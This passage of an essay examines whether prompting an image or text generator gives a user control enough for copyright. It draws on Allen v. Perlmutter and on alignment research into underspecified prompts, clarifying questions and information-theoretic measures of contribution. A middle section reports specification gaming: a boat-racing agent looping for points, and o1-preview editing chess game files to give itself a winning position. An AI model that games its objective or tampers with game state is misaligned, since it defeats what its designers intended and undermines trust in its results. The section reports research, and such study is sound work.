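In *AI Authorship Revisited*, a Communications of the ACM column on the Report, Samuelson noted the Office's suggestion that uncertainty about a prompt's influence may be "inherent in complex AI systems" with billions of parameters. That possibility makes the Office's willingness to reconsider less encouraging, since users might then wait a long time for better control.

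### How well language models guess what a prompt omits

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, a study of underspecification, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models follow long instructions and how well they guess what the instructions omit.

They were mainly concerned with developers, who write one prompt that has to work for every customer. In their example, a developer tells a travel assistant to be friendly and not to handle bookings, but doesn't mention visas. A customer then asks for a week in China in July. Whether the assistant warns him about the visa depends on the model's default behavior. Someone who dislikes a generated cat picture can make another, but a customer who isn't warned may not find out about the visa until he reaches the border.

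Yang and colleagues chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Some came from real prompts and others from a language model asked to anticipate failures or analyse errors. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the other ten, in rotation, so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs, and the model's judgments agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

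Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did this most often with format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7% of cases), and less often with requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%).

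Some of the requirements came from developers' prompts, and the models met 65.2% of those without being told them. The developers had not been good at predicting when this would happen.

Model updates also worsened performance on unstated requirements more often than on stated ones. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to newer versions of a model, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it, and a developer who had never thought about skimming would have had no reason to check.

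Stating every requirement in the prompt is one remedy, but it worked badly. When a prompt contained only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% on average and Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta, met 79.7%. Under the simplifying assumption that meeting one requirement doesn't affect the chance of meeting another, GPT-4o would have about a 5% chance of meeting all 19 at a rate of 85.0%, compared with about 78% at a rate of 98.7%.

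Those figures lend some support to the Copyright Office, since longer prompts gave developers less control over each thing they asked for. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks involved text. Current models surely handle 19 requirements better. It is less clear that the instability has gone away, because a newer model still has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may do so differently from the model it replaced.

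Yang and colleagues then wrote a program that searched for the best set of requirements to state. The program left out requirements that the model met anyway or that made it less likely to meet others. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter and raised accuracy by an average of 3.8%. A copyright lawyer would instead advise the developer to specify more.

### Instructions that say the wrong thing

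The table of the cat's elements does not show misspecification. If a user types "bespectacled" while picturing a monocle, the system follows her instruction and the spectacles count in her favour as an author, even though the cat is not the one she pictured.

When a system pursues a misspecified goal, it can engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded the system for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The trained system drove the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat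 caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

Points had looked like a good measure of racing because a person who races well also collects them. High scores stopped indicating good racing only when the system searched through strategies that no human player would have bothered with.

The problem persists when instructions are in plain English. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the files that recorded the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited those files to give itself a winning position. Whether this was misspecification or underspecification depends partly on how one describes it. One can say that the researchers chose the wrong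 word, "win", or that they left out "by legal moves".

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposed an early remedy, in which a system treats the designer's formula as evidence of what she wants and takes into account which situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot from the discussion of incomplete contracts can illustrate the method. It gets 10 points for each box and loses 1 point for each second. The numbers below are an illustration, not results from the paper.

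1. The designer tries out her formula in a room without a vase. The robot carries a box straight across in four seconds and scores 6, and she is satisfied.
2. The system considers several things she might really want. Suppose there are three: exactly what the formula says; the same, but with a loss of 50 points for a broken vase; or a slow robot that earns 1 point for each second.
3. For each possibility, the system works out how likely she would have been to write this formula. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the situations they have in mind:

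P(formula | true wishes) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the formula produces)

Here β measures how reliably the designer picks a good formula. In this example, β is 1 and her only alternative was a formula that rewards time spent, which makes the robot dawdle for ten seconds. A designer who wanted speed would get a true value of 6 from the formula she wrote and 0 from the alternative, so she would choose the first about 99.8% of the time. A designer who wanted slowness would get 14 from the first and 20 from the alternative, so she would choose the first about 0.2% of the time.

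4. The system uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities, multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the figure from step 3 and rescaling. Slowness nearly drops out. The relative odds of the other two do not change, because in a room with no vase the formula works equally well whether or not she cares about vases.
5. The robot enters a room with a vase. Going through it is worth 6 if she doesn't care and −44 if she does. Going around is worth 4 either way. The paper's method chooses the plan with the best worst case, so the robot goes around.

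The robot would reach this result even without being especially cautious. If it maximized the average value instead, it would still go around as long as it assigned more than a 4% probability to her caring about the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. Robots that took the formula literally often crossed the lava, and robots that used the method rarely did. The method has two drawbacks. A robot that plans for the worst case may also avoid new things that are harmless or useful. Somebody also has to supply the list of possible wishes, and if it contains nothing about vases, the robot breaks the vase.

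The idea behind the method also applies to the cat. A user who does not mention the breed may well not care which it is, because people know that cats come in breeds. But she does not mention paws because it has never occurred to her that a cat might hold a newspaper with anything else. A system should not treat her silence about the hand, or the designer's silence about the vase, as permission.

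### Asking instead of guessing

Sometimes the system cannot infer what the user wants and should ask. A system that drew a picture for the owner of the Siamese cat could not have deduced the cat's breed from her prompt.

Language models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across six kinds of task, the models did 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. They often attempted a full answer before they had the information they needed, then kept their early assumptions when later messages contradicted them.

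Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues found something similar with programming agents in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They replaced detailed reports of software bugs with vague summaries and let the agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions improved performance on the vague tasks by up to 74% compared with not asking. But most of the models were poor at telling a vague report from an adequate one, and they seldom asked questions unless the researchers encouraged them to.

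The usual way of training chatbots may be partly responsible. If people rate one response at a time, an immediate answer can look more helpful than a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer later. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, instead rewarded each response for its estimated effect on the simulated rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, the resulting model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%, even though the usual objection to questions is that they waste time.

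Meera Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the approach to pictures in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2025). Their system lists the things it expects to draw, their attributes, and how uncertain it is about each. It asks about the uncertain ones, and the user can also correct the list directly. In an automated test, the researchers gave one model a target picture and had it answer another model's questions. The resulting pictures scored at least twice as high as pictures made from a single prompt on a measure of how well they matched the target.

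Asking the user questions avoids the conflict that rewriting her prompt creates. If a system silently replaces "cat" with "Siamese cat", the cat's owner gets the right breed without having specified it, but if the system asks her for the breed, she specifies it herself. The Copyright Office would probably treat her answer as one more prompt, and "Siamese" is still only an idea. But unlike a correct guess by the system, her answers would at least count towards the kind of detail that the professors had in mind.

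A system can't ask about everything, however. Midjourney would have had to ask about the floor, the lighting and the stripes of the rainbow before drawing one bunny, and most users would have given up before answering them all. A well-designed system asks only where a wrong guess would matter to the user, and decides the rest itself. The user may be happy with this, but most of the expression in the picture will still come from the system.

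## What it shows that one prompt gives many outputs

When the U.S. Copyright Office ran its prompt for the bespectacled cat a second time, it got "a much different image". The Report treats this as further evidence that users lack control, because if the same words can lead to different pictures, they did not decide which one the user got. The Report also quotes the makers of Udio, a text-to-music system, who tell users that the same text describes an infinite number of possible outputs.

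The U.S. Copyright Office used a better example, from Midjourney's manual, against Allen. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a green ceramic glaze) had produced twelve images of a green, owl-shaped pitcher, but the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes varied widely. The Office argued that even if copyright protected the idea of a celadon owl pitcher, everything else in the pictures came from Midjourney.

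Twelve pictures made from the same prompt are better evidence of what the prompt settled than one picture is. With a single picture, people can argue about whether the prompt implied a certain detail, but if the detail changes while the prompt stays the same, the prompt did not settle it. A detail that stays the same may still not come from the prompt. If all twelve pitchers stood on a bare wooden table, the table might have come from the training pictures, so counting only the details that vary can understate how much the system contributed.

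The Kernochan Center also worried that if writing a prompt gave someone rights in every picture the prompt could produce, those rights would come close to a copyright in a method of making pictures, which the Copyright Act rules out.

Some commenters thought the Office was exaggerating the role of chance. The Intellectual Property Owners Association pointed out that a user who asks Midjourney for a cityscape under water "is going to get a city scape under water". That is true, and everyone who asked for an owl pitcher got one. But the Office would call both the underwater cityscape and the owl pitcher ideas, which copyright does not protect, so the point does little to help the user.

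### Chance in paintings and photographs

A stronger objection is that chance also plays a part in works whose authorship nobody disputes. Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint would land, and a photographer who leaves a camera in a forest cannot control when a deer walks past. Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag were among the commenters who made such comparisons.

The U.S. Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of the texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. The photographer chose the camera's location, angle, speed and exposure. According to the Report, what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". The Kernochan Center also accepted that some randomness is compatible with authorship, as long as the person can "constrain or channel"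 what the program does.

A photographer's copyright does not cover everything that happens to be in the frame. Allen relied on *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, a 2013 appeals court decision about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that the court had found many parts of the picture unprotected, including the pose, the clothes and the church against a bright blue sky.

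The Pollock comparison limits what can be concluded from the owl pitchers. If Pollock had tried to repeat a painting with the same colours and movements, the drops would have fallen differently, yet he would have been the author of both versions. Variation shows that a person left something open, but judging their degree of control also requires knowing how much they decided.

The wildlife photographer is a harder case for the Office. The deer may be the most striking thing in the picture, and the photographer made only a few decisions about the camera. Allen said his prompts covered composition, colours, tone and style, which seems like at least as many decisions. But a camera's position determines exactly which trees appear behind the deer, while a prompt for a certain style of composition leaves the placement of everything to the system.

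### Measuring what a prompt settles

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1948, has separate measures for what a prompt settles and what it leaves open. Let Y be the output. Its entropy, H(Y), measures how uncertain one is about the output before seeing it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of output y, and entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 16 equally likely images takes four such questions, so the entropy is 4 bits.

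Now let X be the prompt. The conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the prompt. The mutual information is the difference, or how much knowing the prompt reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a system can draw only 16 owl pitchers. Each is squat or tall, has green or amber eyes, has a crest or no crest, and has its handle on the left or the right. Users can type only "squat" or "tall", and half type each word. The system draws a pitcher of the requested height and sets each of the other three features by coin toss.

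- Before anyone sees the prompt, all 16 pitchers are equally likely, so H(Y) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits.
- After the prompt, 8 equally likely pitchers remain, so H(Y|X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- The prompt therefore settles I(X;Y) = 4 − 3 = 1 bit, a quarter of the total.

The Office's argument from variation concerns H(Y|X), the 3 bits that change when a user repeats the prompt. Its remark about the degree of control concerns I(X;Y). The two are consistent because a work can involve both a lot of randomness and a lot of control. If a rough description of a drip painting takes 1,000 bits and the painter determines 600 of them, chance determines the other 400. That is far more than the 3 bits left to chance in the pitcher, but the painter has determined 60% of the painting, while the person who typed "squat" has determined only 25% of the pitcher.

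An output can also be perfectly predictable without anyone controlling it. If the system drew the same tall pitcher whatever the user typed, H(Y|X) and I(X;Y) would both be zero.

These measures do not distinguish between ideas and expression. If one in a million of the pictures people make with Midjourney shows a celadon owl pitcher, then those three words supply about 20 bits, much more than "squat" does. The Office would call all 20 bits an idea. Its test would require starting with the set of all celadon owl pitchers and asking how much further the prompt narrowed it. This prompt did not narrow it at all. Someone still has to decide where the idea stops, because no formula determines it.

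It is also impossible to list every picture an image generator might make, along with its probability. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) proposes a substitute that works from samples. It compares how similar the pictures in a sample are to one another with how similar their prompts are. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set, with near-duplicates counted as one, and the method splits it into two factors:

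Vendi = Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi

The conditional factor is the variety that remains given the prompts, and the information factor is the variety associated with differences between prompts. The factors multiply because they are counts, whereas bits are logarithms, which add. If all 16 pitchers were treated as completely different, the split would be 16 = 8 × 2. A method like this could quantify the Office's impression that the twelve pitchers vary "wildly", although the result would depend on how the researcher measured similarity.

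### Why a repeatable picture can still be out of the user's control

A user can remove nearly all the variation by fixing the seed. Suppose she types "squat" with the seed 123 and gets a squat pitcher with amber eyes, no crest and a handle on the left. If she does the same tomorrow, she gets the same pitcher. Somebody who judged her control only by variation would conclude that she had determined every feature of the pitcher.

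But she never chose the amber eyes. If she would prefer green ones, she has no way of knowing whether 124 is more likely than 122 to produce them. She can repeat the picture, but she cannot deliberately change one feature of it. So showing that Midjourney can reproduce an image almost exactly would not help Allen much.

Mutual information can also be a misleading measure of control. Suppose the seed counts as part of what the user typed, users choose seeds arbitrarily, and the seeds lead to all the combinations of eyes, crest and handle equally often. Then the input completely determines the pitcher, and I(X;Y) rises from 1 bit to 4. This would imply that the user controls everything about the pitcher, even though the seed she typed meant nothing to her.

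### From the intention to the output

The way out is to include what the user wanted. Let Z be the pitcher she has in mind, and suppose that the 16 possibilities are equally likely. She turns Z into a prompt X, and the system turns X into an output Y. If the system learns about her intention only through the prompt, then a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X)

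In words, the output cannot reflect more of her intention than the prompt expressed, and it cannot reflect more of her intention than it reflects of the prompt. The reason is easier to see if one writes out the differences:

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z)

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|Y)

Neither subtracted term can be negative. I(X;Y|Z) measures what in the prompt affected the output but was unrelated to her intention, such as an arbitrary seed. I(Z;X|Y) measures what the prompt revealed about her intention that the output does not reflect.

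The table gives the results in bits for the pitchers, now allowing prompts that describe more than the shape.

| What happens | I(Z;X) | I(X;Y) | I(Z;Y) | Chance of the exact pitcher she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She states the shape, and the system obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 8 |
| She states the shape and adds an arbitrary seed | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 8 |
| She states all four features, but the system follows only the shape | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 8 |
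| She states all four features, and the system obeys | 4 | 4 | 4 | Certain |

The professors who thought that prompts could be detailed enough were talking about I(Z;X), which a user can raise by writing more. The Office replied that detailed prompts do not control how the system processes them, which concerns I(X;Y). Both have to be high, because a longer prompt doesn't help if the system follows only the shape, and a system that follows the whole prompt doesn't help a user who mentions only the shape.

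A high I(Z;Y) does not mean that users get what they want. A system could always draw a squat pitcher when asked for a tall one, and a tall one when asked for a squat one. Every pitcher would be the wrong shape, but the output would still carry 1 bit about the intention, because anyone who knew about the fault could work out what the user had asked for.

Users can also get what they want without any mutual information. Suppose nine users in ten want amber eyes and nobody mentions it. A system that always draws amber eyes will satisfy most of them, although the eye colour carries no information about what any particular user wanted. Some of the unstated requirements that language models met in the experiments by Yang and colleagues were probably like this. An alignment researcher would be pleased with such a default, but it gives the user no claim to authorship, because she would have got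 amber eyes whatever she wanted. Mutual information is therefore more relevant to the copyright question than to the alignment question.

The inequality also assumes that information from the user reaches the system only through the prompt. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations. If the user mentioned last week that she collects crested owls, the system may draw a crest that today's prompt did not request, and the output can then reflect more of her intention than the prompt does. Counting last week's remark as part of X restores the inequality. An alignment researcher could reasonably do that, but it would be odd to tell a court that the remark was an instruction about this picture.

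### Scoring a person's share of a text

Language models assign a probability to every token, so researchers can calculate these quantities for text without inventing a toy example. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, defined a score for the share of a text's information that comes from the user's input:

φ = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y)

Here I(y) = −log p(y) is the surprisal of the text, which measures how improbable it is under the model without the user's input, and I(y|x) is its surprisal given that input. The formula applies to a single text, while mutual information is an average over all of them. For any squat pitcher in the toy example, the surprisal falls from 4 bits to 3, so φ is 25%.

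To test the score, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had language models polish the full text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order, as they should if the score tracks how much the user supplied. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86%, and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

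Three annotators then judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution. The majority agreed with the score 95.93% of the time. High agreement was more likely because the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and told the annotators to judge contribution by the proportion of information that came from the human. The result shows that people can apply this definition, but it doesn't show whether they would have chosen it themselves.

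The score also fell when the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. This quantifies the Office's argument from variation, that a prompt accounts for less of any one output when it allows more of them. It also means that a user's measured contribution can drop because someone changed the temperature setting, even if the prompt stays the same. Asking for a longer article from the same title also lowered the score.

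Xie and colleagues warned that their score does not measure creativity or authorship. It covers only text and does not count the work of selecting or editing the model's output.

Later work found a more serious problem, similar to the one with seeds. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes added nothing to the news. But such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and easy to predict with it, so copying it counts as a large human contribution. With one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the codes raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.75. In a smaller test, articles written from a summary of the story's main points averaged only 0.71.

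Amin and colleagues also scored the same articles with the full prompt and again with the codes removed from the prompt but not from the article. Removing the codes lowered the average for one model from 0.85 to 0.15. A company that logged the full prompt would conclude that a person had supplied most of the article, while a teacher who saw only the rest of the prompt would conclude that the person had supplied little of it.

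Deleting odd codes before scoring would not solve this, because names, quotations and measurements are also hard to predict and easy to copy, and they may be what the user contributed. No score calculated from a prompt and an output can show who wrote the prompt, either. The user may have spent a week writing it or pasted it from another chatbot. Amin and colleagues proved that if both histories fit the record, any estimate of the user's contribution must be wrong in one of them by at least half of the amount in dispute. So even if Allen had disclosed his prompts, the Office could not have determined from the text alone that he wrote them, and would have needed drafts, logs or his word.

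*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) objects to comparing the user's input with no input at all, because every user has to at least say what the text is about. It instead compares an article with what a model would write from its headline. The method extracts the facts from the article, has the model write a new article from them, and measures how surprising the result is to a model that has seen only the headline. It then removes facts until the rewritten article is no more surprising than one written from the headline alone. The new score is the fraction of the facts removed.

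The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles by human writers and 0.0 for articles that the model had written from the headlines. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back made little difference to the underlying measurements, which suggests that the method responds to content more than to wording. But articles by a different language model also scored as somewhat original, so a positive score does not prove that a person contributed anything.

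Sharma and colleagues had peer review in mind, where a reviewer who finds four errors in a paper deserves credit even if a chatbot writes the sentences. Copyright would give the reviewer little or nothing for finding them, because it doesn't protect facts or ideas. A poet who described an ordinary sunset in words nobody else would have chosen might score close to zero by their method, even though the words would be her own.

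## Whether repeated prompting and choosing add up to control

Someone who types "celadon owl pitcher" once and accepts the result has decided very little about the picture. Jason Allen says he prompted Midjourney at least 624 times to make one picture. His lawsuit, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is mainly about whether repeated prompting and choosing gave him the control that a single prompt does not.

### The picture and the lawsuit

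The picture, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), a lawyers' article on the case, Allen told the court he had asked for women in Victorian dresses performing opera on a stage, with an audience, a window onto the outside world and a space helmet for each performer.

He applied to register the picture in September 2022, named himself as its only author and did not mention AI. The Office found out from the press coverage and asked for his prompts. Allen refused, on the grounds that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. He described his method in general terms instead, and the U.S. Copyright Office summarized it for the court:

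1. Allen entered text prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four pictures in a two-by-two grid.
2. He chose a picture and used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which makes four new pictures similar to the chosen one in style and composition.
3. He accepted one picture as close to what he had intended.
4. He enlarged it, touched up flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with a program called Gigapixel AI.

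The examiner thought the later edits had added some new creative authorship. The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own contributions if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made, which would have taken only a brief statement. Allen found this "troubling" and kept claiming the whole picture. The Office refused registration three times between December 2022 and September 2023, and he sued a year later.

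Allen could therefore probably have obtained a narrow copyright registration years ago. The Office argues that his refusal to disclaim the AI-generated material is enough to defeat his claim. That argument works only if Midjourney's picture contains a good deal that he didn't author, so the court can hardly avoid the question of control.

The judge in *Allen v. Perlmutter* is William J. Martinez, according to Law360. The last filing listed by Artificial Inventor, the project behind Stephen Thaler's lawsuit, is Allen's reply of 27 February 2026. In *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker wrote about it.

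### Effort and dice

The Office gives two reasons why repeated prompting does not help a claim to copyright. The first is the rule from *Feist* that effort is irrelevant. The Office also cites *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a 2008 decision about detailed digital models of Toyota's cars. The models took a great deal of skilled labour, but Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that they had no copyright because they only copied what the cars looked like. Tenth Circuit decisions bind the court in Colorado.

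This reason is sound, but Allen's 624 prompts might show creative decisions as well as effort. A novelist who rewrites a sentence 600 times doesn't get a stronger copyright for the effort, but each rewrite is also a decision about the sentence, and those decisions do count. The Office still has to explain why Allen's decisions did not shape his picture.

The U.S. Copyright Office's second reason, given in the Report, is that revising and resubmitting a prompt is like "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more pictures to choose from, but no more control over how the system makes any of them. The Authors Guild compared the process to a roulette wheel. A gambler who bets on 17 all night will probably see it come up, but she has no control over where the ball lands.

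In its brief, the U.S. Copyright Office treats the 624 prompts as evidence against Allen. If he had controlled the expression, it argues, he would not have had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something he found acceptable. This argument goes too far, because painters scrape off failed attempts and photographers take hundreds of frames, and they are still authors. The test should be whether a failed attempt helps the person aim the next one.

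The dice comparison fits best when someone resubmits the same prompt. Changing the prompt changes the odds of getting a particular image. If Allen added space helmets to his prompt halfway through, the later grids presumably had more helmets than the earlier ones. He could also learn from failed attempts which words affected the images, even if Midjourney kept no memory of those attempts.

The Copyright Office has a good answer to this argument, though not in quite these terms. Whatever Allen learned from his first 623 prompts went into his last one, and a stranger who typed the same words on her first attempt would have had the same control over the picture. The earlier prompts then look like research, which may lead to a better prompt but doesn't change what a prompt can do.

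### What Allen and his supporters reply

IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that Allen's motion relies heavily on how little creativity copyright requires. Allen argued that the picture could not be called "garden variety" because it had won a state art competition. The Office replied that it had never called the picture that. It had refused registration because most of the creativity in the picture was not Allen's.

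Allen also accused the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods". The objection has some force, because the *Meshwerks* court said it looked only at the final product and not at the process, while the Office looked closely at the process. If Allen had painted the same picture by hand, the Office would have registered all of it. But the Office can't tell who originated a picture without knowing something about how it was made. The *Meshwerks* rule stops people from using hard work as a substitute for originality, and it would be odd to read it as forbidding any inquiry into who did what.

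Allen's argument from photography is better. He argued that courts have never refused a photographer copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the specific results, so it is arbitrary to require it of him. The Office answered that all or nearly all of the expression in his picture came from random noise and Midjourney's model. It also pointed to a sentence in which Allen wrote that he had "refined this idea over 600 times", and treated the word "idea" as an admission.

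Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, rejects the Office's whole standard in *Prompting Progress*. He argues that neither the Constitution nor the Copyright Act requires authors to have sufficient control, avoid randomness, predict the final work or dictate specific results. His objection to requiring prediction is convincing, and the Office itself now says that control matters rather than predictability. The control requirement is harder to dismiss, because in *Reid* the Supreme Court described the author as the person who translates an idea into expression, and a person can't do that without deciding at least some of what the expression will be.

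Yiyang Mei argued in *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) that the Office had misunderstood what users do. On her account, they adjust, refine, select and arrange in a continuing exchange with the system, and so influence the output far more than the comparison to a client instructing an artist suggests. She proposed a simpler registration process that accepts AI as part of creation. Her description and the Office's can't both be right about the same session, because in a real exchange what the user does at one step affects what the system does at the next, and someone rolling dice has no such influence.

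### How much a choice can convey

The difference is large enough to calculate. If Allen chose one picture from 624 grids of four, he chose from 624 × 4 = 2,496 pictures. A choice among 2,496 possibilities conveys at most

log₂ 2,496 ≈ 11.3 bits.

The real figure would be lower if most of the pictures were obviously unsuitable. The estimate covers only his choosing and leaves out whatever the words of his prompts contributed.

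Extra grids add little, because doubling the number of pictures adds only one bit. To convey 40 bits by choosing one picture, a user would need 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, pictures to choose from. At four pictures a minute, that would take more than 500,000 years.

If each choice shapes the next grid, the information adds up across rounds. Choosing one picture from four conveys at most 2 bits, so 20 rounds can convey up to 40 bits, and 624 rounds up to 624 × 2 = 1,248 bits. That maximum is about 110 times as high as before, with the same number of pictures.

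In a toy example, a picture has 20 features, each with two equally likely settings, and the user knows which setting she wants for each.

| What she does | How many pictures she sees | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rolls until a picture matches exactly | About 1,050,000 on average | All 20 features |
| Re-rolls 624 grids and takes the best picture | 2,496 | Usually at least 17 features, and all 20 about once in 420 attempts |
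| Starts from a picture with 10 features right and uses variations | About 78 on average | All 20 features |

In the last row, each grid contains four copies of the current picture, each with one randomly chosen feature changed. She picks a copy if it is an improvement and otherwise keeps the current picture. After an average of about 19 grids, she has exactly the picture she wanted, though she never told the system what to change.

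The middle row helps explain why people like Allen feel a picture is theirs. Plain re-rolling can bring a patient user quite close to what she had in mind. But she discards 2,495 pictures to get there, and she cannot influence how each new picture differs from the last.

### Whether Allen's choices carried forward

The U.S. Copyright Office says Allen's repeated prompting and choosing did not add up to control. In a footnote to its brief, it writes that nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. It adds that at each stage Allen could only accept an entire picture or reject it and start again.

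That is hard to reconcile with the brief's description of the variations feature. A user who picks a picture and asks for variations has neither accepted it as final nor started again. A diffusion model can make variations by adding some noise to the chosen picture, but not enough to erase its layout, and then removing the noise in a slightly different way. The layout survives into the next grid because the user chose it. Midjourney's exact method may have been different, but its feature returned pictures "similar to the chosen image's overall style and composition", so it carried something forward from the chosen picture.

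How much information Allen's choices could convey depends on how often he generated new images from a picture he had chosen, and the brief does not make that clear. If he typed 624 prompts and asked for variations once at the end, the maximum rises only from 11.3 bits to 13.3. If he chose a picture in every grid and built the next grid from it, the maximum is 1,248 bits. The Office's comparison to rolling dice fits the first case well but the second poorly.

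His choices could have conveyed at most 1,248 bits, and with Midjourney they probably conveyed far fewer. The four variations may have differed mainly in ways he didn't care about. Each also changed many things at once, so he might have had to give up a dress he liked to get a better window. The user in the toy example could keep every improvement, but few people using an image generator in 2022 could rely on that.

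The Office argues that the court should review its decision deferentially and consider only the record the Office had. Battat (2026), in *A ‘Slippery Business’*, proposes treating authorship as a mixed question of law and fact. The factfinder would establish what the person contributed and how much control they had, and the court would decide for itself whether that was enough. On this view, Allen's position on the facts is weak because he withheld his prompts, so the court may have no evidence of which pictures he picked along the way or what he did with them. But the court would owe the Office no deference on whether a long chain of choices can amount to authorship.

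The U.S. Copyright Office would probably say that repeated prompting and choosing can't add up to control, even with perfect records. Its Report compares choosing among AI outputs to tending a living garden. The comparison comes from *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which the Seventh Circuit held that an artist had no copyright in a large wildflower display he had planted in a Chicago park, because a garden owes its form to the forces of nature. Dog breeding is perhaps an even closer match for generating variations of an AI output. A breeder picks the puppies she likes in each generation, and after many generations the dogs look very much as she wished, but most people would hesitate to call her their author.

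The garden, however, was a difficult case partly because it kept changing. Flowers spread and die after the gardener has chosen them, and the court also doubted that anything so changeable could count as fixed. A picture file doesn't change in this way. The Office's own test is whether the user determined the work's expressive elements, and it would be hard to argue that a user who chose every visible feature of a picture through a thousand small selections had not done so.

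### The engraver and the clap of thunder

Allen also makes an argument that does not depend on his having steered Midjourney. He says an artist may select an outcome entirely outside his control and "adopt" it as his own.

He took this from *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 appeals court decision about mezzotints, a kind of engraving, of old paintings that were no longer in copyright. Judge Jerome Frank held that the engravings had their own copyright because they differed from the paintings. He added that it would not matter if the differences were accidental. Bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might cause a copyist to produce a variation by mistake, and the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

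The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the engravers in the case had varied the paintings on purpose, so the remark about thunder was not necessary to the decision and does not bind anyone. It adds that Frank was describing a man whose own hand had slipped, and did not suggest that a person could become the author of somebody else's expression by approving it. If approval were enough, the builder in *M.G.B. Homes* would have become the author of the floor plans when he approved them.

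*Authors and Machines* (2019), by Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo, supports this distinction. It argues that an author must conceive a work and either execute it or have someone or something execute it under the author's control. The startled engraver meets both requirements, since he planned an engraving and was carrying out his plan when the thunder startled him. A person who only describes a picture and waits has conceived it but has not executed it. The paper accepts that some works made with machines may have no author.

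Allen weakened the adoption argument when he conceded in his motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. He could answer that he spent weeks asking for his picture and didn't just find it, but that answer relies on his prompts to connect him to the picture. Adoption can't make up for the difference between what he asked for and what he got, since people can adopt things they have no connection to.

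### Training systems on what people approve

Much of alignment depends on people approving things they did not plan. Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer helpful, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer.

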